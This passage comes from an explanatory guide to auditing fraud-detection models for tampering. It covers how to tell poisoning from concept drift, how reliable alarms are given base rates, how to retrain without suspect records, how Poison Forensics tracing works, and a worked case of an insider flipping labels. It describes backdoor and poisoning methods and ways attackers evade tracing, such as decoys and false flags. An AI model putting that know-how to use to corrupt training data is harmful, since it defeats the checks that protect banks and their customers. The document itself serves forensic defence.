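| A broken data feed | From a certain hour, a feature is blank, zero or constant for every payment that uses the feed | Scores return to normal when the auditor recalculates the feature from the raw payments |
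| Too few examples | Recall is low on a rare kind of fraud and varies with the random seed | The ledger and case files contain few such frauds, and nobody has removed or relabelled any |
| A decision to spare good customers | Customers of long standing get low scores or automatic approval | Someone with authority approved the exemption beforehand, and it covers no more than they approved |

These observations can be misleading. For example, an engineer could sabotage a feed so that it fails only for certain accounts. An accidental breakdown would normally affect every payment that uses the feed, including many that no fraudster could profit from.

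A new fraud method and a changed model both lower recall. The auditor can't tell them apart from the monthly figures alone, but can by running an old model on new frauds. Suppose recall at garden centres falls from 80% in March to 30% in June. If the March model also catches only about 30% of the June frauds, the frauds have probably changed. If it catches about 80%, the model has changed. If it catches 30% with the feature values in the bank's log but 80% with values recalculated from the raw payments, the problem is in the feature data.

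Concept drift is a change in the patterns a model has to recognise. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that drift caused by attackers depends on the deployed classifier, while most methods for detecting drift treat it as independent of the classifier. Fraudsters who notice that a new model passes small payments at night will make more of them. A rise in such frauds after a release therefore does not show that an insider told anyone about the weak spot.

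An attacker can also poison the data while a real change is under way. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes attacks that slow, exaggerate or prevent a model's adaptation to real drift. Other attacks add false records while the data is stable, so the model reacts to a change that never happened.

Slow poisoning is especially hard to tell from ordinary drift, because each retrained model differs little from the last. The auditor should compare every version with one fixed version from before the suspected start, testing them all on the same frauds. A loss of two percentage points a month may look like chance, but it adds up to 24 points in a year.

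The auditor can then check who made the payments that shifted the model. Changes in shopping habits involve thousands of unrelated customers, whereas the attacker in the Milan simulations used 30 accounts. If retraining without a few dozen linked accounts reverses most of the loss, ordinary drift is unlikely to be the cause. Lunghi and colleagues note that retraining can give the most recent data disproportionate influence, so even a few accounts may have a large effect.

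### How often an alarm is right

If tampering is rare, most alarms are false even when the detector is good. Suppose a detector flags 90% of tampered models and 5% of clean ones, and one model in 1,000 has been tampered with. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 90 of the 100 tampered ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, would be correct.

Nobody knows what share of models have been tampered with, and the fraction of alarms that are correct depends heavily on it. If one model in 100 had been tampered with, about 15% of the alarms would be correct.

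A second piece of evidence can be added with this rule:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if tampered ÷ chance if clean)

The odds of tampering start at 1 to 999. The first alarm multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. For the second piece of evidence, the auditor has to use the chances of seeing that evidence among models the first check has already flagged. If the two checks are independent, these chances are the same as they are among all models. The table shows how much the result depends on whether the checks are independent.

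| Evidence | Multiplies the odds by | Probability of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 18 | 1.8% |
| plus an independent alarm of equal quality | 18 | 24% |
| plus an alarm that mostly repeats the first | 1.2 | 2.1% |
| plus an independent finding that is very rare in clean models | 500 | 90% |

In the third row, the second check flags 95% of the tampered models that the first check flagged, but also 80% of the clean models that the first check flagged. This can easily happen if both checks use the same data. For example, a ranking of rare leaves and a constraint solver use the same trees, so both could flag an honest plant subscription with unusually low scores. Two tests that use the bank's labels may also both react to the same honest labelling mistakes.

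The finding in the last row occurs in half of all tampered models but only one clean model in 1,000. It might be a tree in the deployed file that differs from the one an exact rerun produces, with no record of who changed it. A check for this misses many kinds of tampering, but a positive result is much stronger evidence than one from another sensitive detector with many false alarms. Evidence from a separate source, such as the card network's chargebacks or the access logs, is also less likely to repeat an earlier error.

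### Retraining without the suspected records

An auditor who suspects that a set of 200 training records caused the weak spot can retrain the model without them, using the same code and seed, and see whether the weak spot disappears. Removing any 200 records may change a model slightly, so the auditor should also retrain it several times, each time leaving out 200 similar records chosen at random, and check that the weak spot remains.

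Removing relabelled frauds from the training data can give the wrong answer. In the running example, 1,800 ordinary payments also fit the exempted pattern. Once the 200 relabelled frauds are removed, every remaining record that fits the pattern is labelled "legitimate", so the model may still pass payments that fit it. Correcting the 200 labels is a better test because it recreates the data the bank should have had.

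The auditor then has to test the new model on frauds outside its training data, because the model may have memorised the records with corrected labels. If no other frauds of this kind are available, the auditor can correct 100 of the labels, leave the other 100 records out of training and test the model on them.

If the weak spot remains after both tests, the false labels the auditor found were not its only cause. Someone may also have changed the feature code, or there may be more false labels.

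### Finding the date and the change

Archived models can show when the weak spot first appeared. The auditor tests archived versions on the same set of frauds and looks for the earliest version that fails to flag them. If the weak spot has been there ever since it appeared, repeatedly halving the range finds that version among 365 daily models in at most nine steps. An insider who edits the file only on certain days would break that assumption, so testing all 365 is safer.

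The auditor then lists everything that changed between the last normal version and the first suspicious one, including labels, database queries, feature code, settings and software. Code histories and access logs record who made each change. A large bank may make dozens of changes between two versions, so a change made in that period is only a possible cause. To identify the actual cause, the auditor reverses the changes one at a time, retraining the model after each reversal. If no single reversal removes the weak spot, two changes may each be enough to produce it, and the auditor has to reverse them together.

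### Tracing the responsible records

Sometimes the auditor has a fraud that the model wrongly passed but no suspected records. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method for neural networks that starts from one such error:

1. Estimate how each training record affected the network's parameters, and divide the records into two groups with similar effects.
2. Make the network forget one group through a short period of further training.
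3. Give it the original input again. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, set that group aside as innocent.
4. Divide the remaining records again, and stop when no further group can be set aside.

The third step gave a clear signal in one test on small photographs. The tampered network initially gave the attacker's chosen label a probability of about 91%, calculated from its average error. Forgetting an innocent group raised this to 98%, while forgetting the poisoned group lowered it to 0.1%.

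Shan and colleagues tested their method on six kinds of poisoning attack. At least 98.4% of the records it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of all poisoned records. The test closest to fraud detection used a malware classifier trained on 600,000 files, with a backdoor that made it classify malicious programs as harmless. In that test, 99.2% of the flagged records were poisoned, and the method took about an hour. When the researchers used spectral signatures for the same task, only 2.1% of the flagged records were poisoned.

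Attackers could make tracing harder, but doing so would mostly weaken their own attack. In one experiment, 10,000 decoy records reduced the share of correctly blamed records from 99.8% to 94.1%, while the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 21%.

The method can also help separate poisoning from other errors. An ordinary mistake depends on many training records, so forgetting either group should change it. In tests, the method attributed none of about 2,500 ordinary mistakes and evasion attacks to poisoning.

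The method may be less reliable on payment data. The researchers tested it only on images and malware, and their standard backdoor experiments poisoned 10% of the training data, compared with 0.0002% in the running example. The method also assumes that the attacker cannot edit the finished model. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends tracing to joint training schemes. Its 2024 version reports that the method of Shan and colleagues does less well when the training data is unbalanced, as fraud data always is.

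Tracing in a joint scheme depends on which records the coordinator has kept. Jia and colleagues' method needs stored copies of the shared model and the members' contributions from some training rounds. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a study of tampered code-writing models, notes that other tracing methods for joint training usually need similar records. A consortium therefore has to start saving these records before anything goes wrong. *UTrace* (2024) addresses tracing in schemes whose members keep their data private.

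Boosted trees don't have the kind of parameters used in the first step, but the auditor can instead group the records by source and retrain the model without each group. With 50 investigators, this means 50 training runs, each without one investigator's cases. If two investigators falsified labels together, leaving out only one of them may not be enough, so the auditor should also leave out groups of people who work together.

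Shan and colleagues warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone arranges an error so that tracing leads to an innocent data supplier. At a bank, an insider could enter false labels through a colleague's account. Because tracing identifies only the data records involved, the auditor needs reliable provenance information and human judgement to determine who was responsible.

### Three separate findings

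An auditor may be able to prove that a model is harmful without knowing the cause, or prove the cause without knowing whether anyone intended the harm. The audit report should therefore present harm, cause and intent as separate findings.

| Finding | Evidence it requires | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a harmful weak spot | Independently confirmed frauds that it passes far more often than a comparison model does | A low score for an unusual pattern |
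| A specific change caused it | A rerun in which reversing that change removes the weak spot | A change with the right date |
| Someone intended it | Evidence of who made the change and that they knew its effect, such as messages, concealment or personal gain | The change itself, however harmful |

Financial auditors make the same distinction. The PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the US standard on fraud in audits of company accounts, treats intent as the main difference between fraud and error. It lists three conditions that are generally present in fraud: an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and a way for the person to justify the act to themselves. It also cautions that suspicious signs can appear without fraud, since documents get lost and people who report fraud can be mistaken. An explanation that several colleagues agree on may still be false, because they may be colluding.

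Both this standard and its international counterpart, the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), leave it to others to decide whether fraud has legally occurred. Neither covers audits of fraud classifiers, but their approach suits such audits well.

Concealing a change is often better evidence of intent than the change itself. An employee who makes an honest mistake has no reason to delete log entries, backdate an approval or, as prosecutors allege in the Two Sigma case, make further changes to hide the first ones.

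Profit is harder to interpret because thieves could discover the exemption in the running example by trial and error. Unlike the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, it needs no secret key. Thieves who found it this way would probably leave a series of failed attempts with other amounts and times. If the frauds fit the exemption from the first day, the thieves are more likely to have had inside information.

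### From first anomaly to report

Suppose the bank in the running example trains a new model at the start of each month, and the exemption covers payments of 40 to 45 euros to garden centres before six in the morning. At the end of June, the auditor finds 35 such payments since April among the card network's chargebacks. The bank's model had passed all of them.

This could be because customers can only file chargebacks on payments that went through. The auditor therefore also counts the frauds of this kind that the model flagged. It flagged 40 between January and March but none since, although it still flags about four frauds of other kinds for each one it misses.

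The customers might also have disputed genuine purchases, perhaps because they didn't recognize the shop's name on their statements. Independent investigators contact all 35 and confirm that none of them made the payment they disputed.

To rule out a new fraud method, the auditor next runs the 35 frauds through the March model, which flags 28 of them, or 80%. The April model flags none. Both models get the same feature values, which match values recalculated from the raw payments, so a broken feed is not the cause. The auditor can now report a harmful weak spot that first appeared in the April model.

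Apart from the newest payments, the training inputs for March and April differ in two ways. A data scientist increased the minimum leaf size, and on 27 March someone changed 200 labels from "fraud" to "legitimate", all on payments that fit the pattern. The leaf size could be an innocent cause, because larger leaves might have mixed these frauds with ordinary payments. The auditor reruns the April training with each change reversed in turn:

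| Training run | Frauds flagged, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| April inputs, unchanged | 0 |
| Old leaf size, changed labels | 0 |
| New leaf size, original labels | 28 |

None of the 35 frauds was in the April training data, so the model in the last row cannot have memorised them. The changed labels caused the weak spot.

Those changes could still have been an honest correction, for example if staff had first recorded complaints as fraud when a garden centre had charged customers twice by mistake. But the case files record no such reason, and when independent investigators judge the 200 cases again without seeing either label, they find fraud in 190. The auditor can report that a specific and unjustified change caused the weak spot.

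The access log records the change under one employee's account. A colleague might have used that account, so the auditor checks the device and the building's entry records, which show that the employee was in the office and using their own laptop. The change could also have been a faulty bulk edit, but the stored query selects garden centres, amounts from 40 to 45 euros and times before six, and nobody is likely to have combined those conditions by accident.

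The auditor then looks at who received the money. Suppose 30 of the 35 payments went to one shop, whose owner lives at the employee's address. If one employee in 500 had such a link by chance, a search of all 500 employees with access would turn up one on average. But here the employee was identified from the log before anyone checked addresses, so a coincidence is much less likely. The auditor should also mention evidence that points the other way. At these amounts, 200 frauds a year would bring in only about 8,500 euros, a small gain for someone risking their career.

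Finally, the employee may have run a query that a manager wrote, believing it was a routine correction. The auditor interviews the employee and the manager separately and compares their accounts with their messages and the query's edit history. If the accounts conflict, the auditor has to investigate further, as the IAASB standard requires in a financial audit. The auditor can then report the weak spot and its cause as established facts, present the evidence for and against intent, and leave any criminal accusation to the bank's lawyers and the police.
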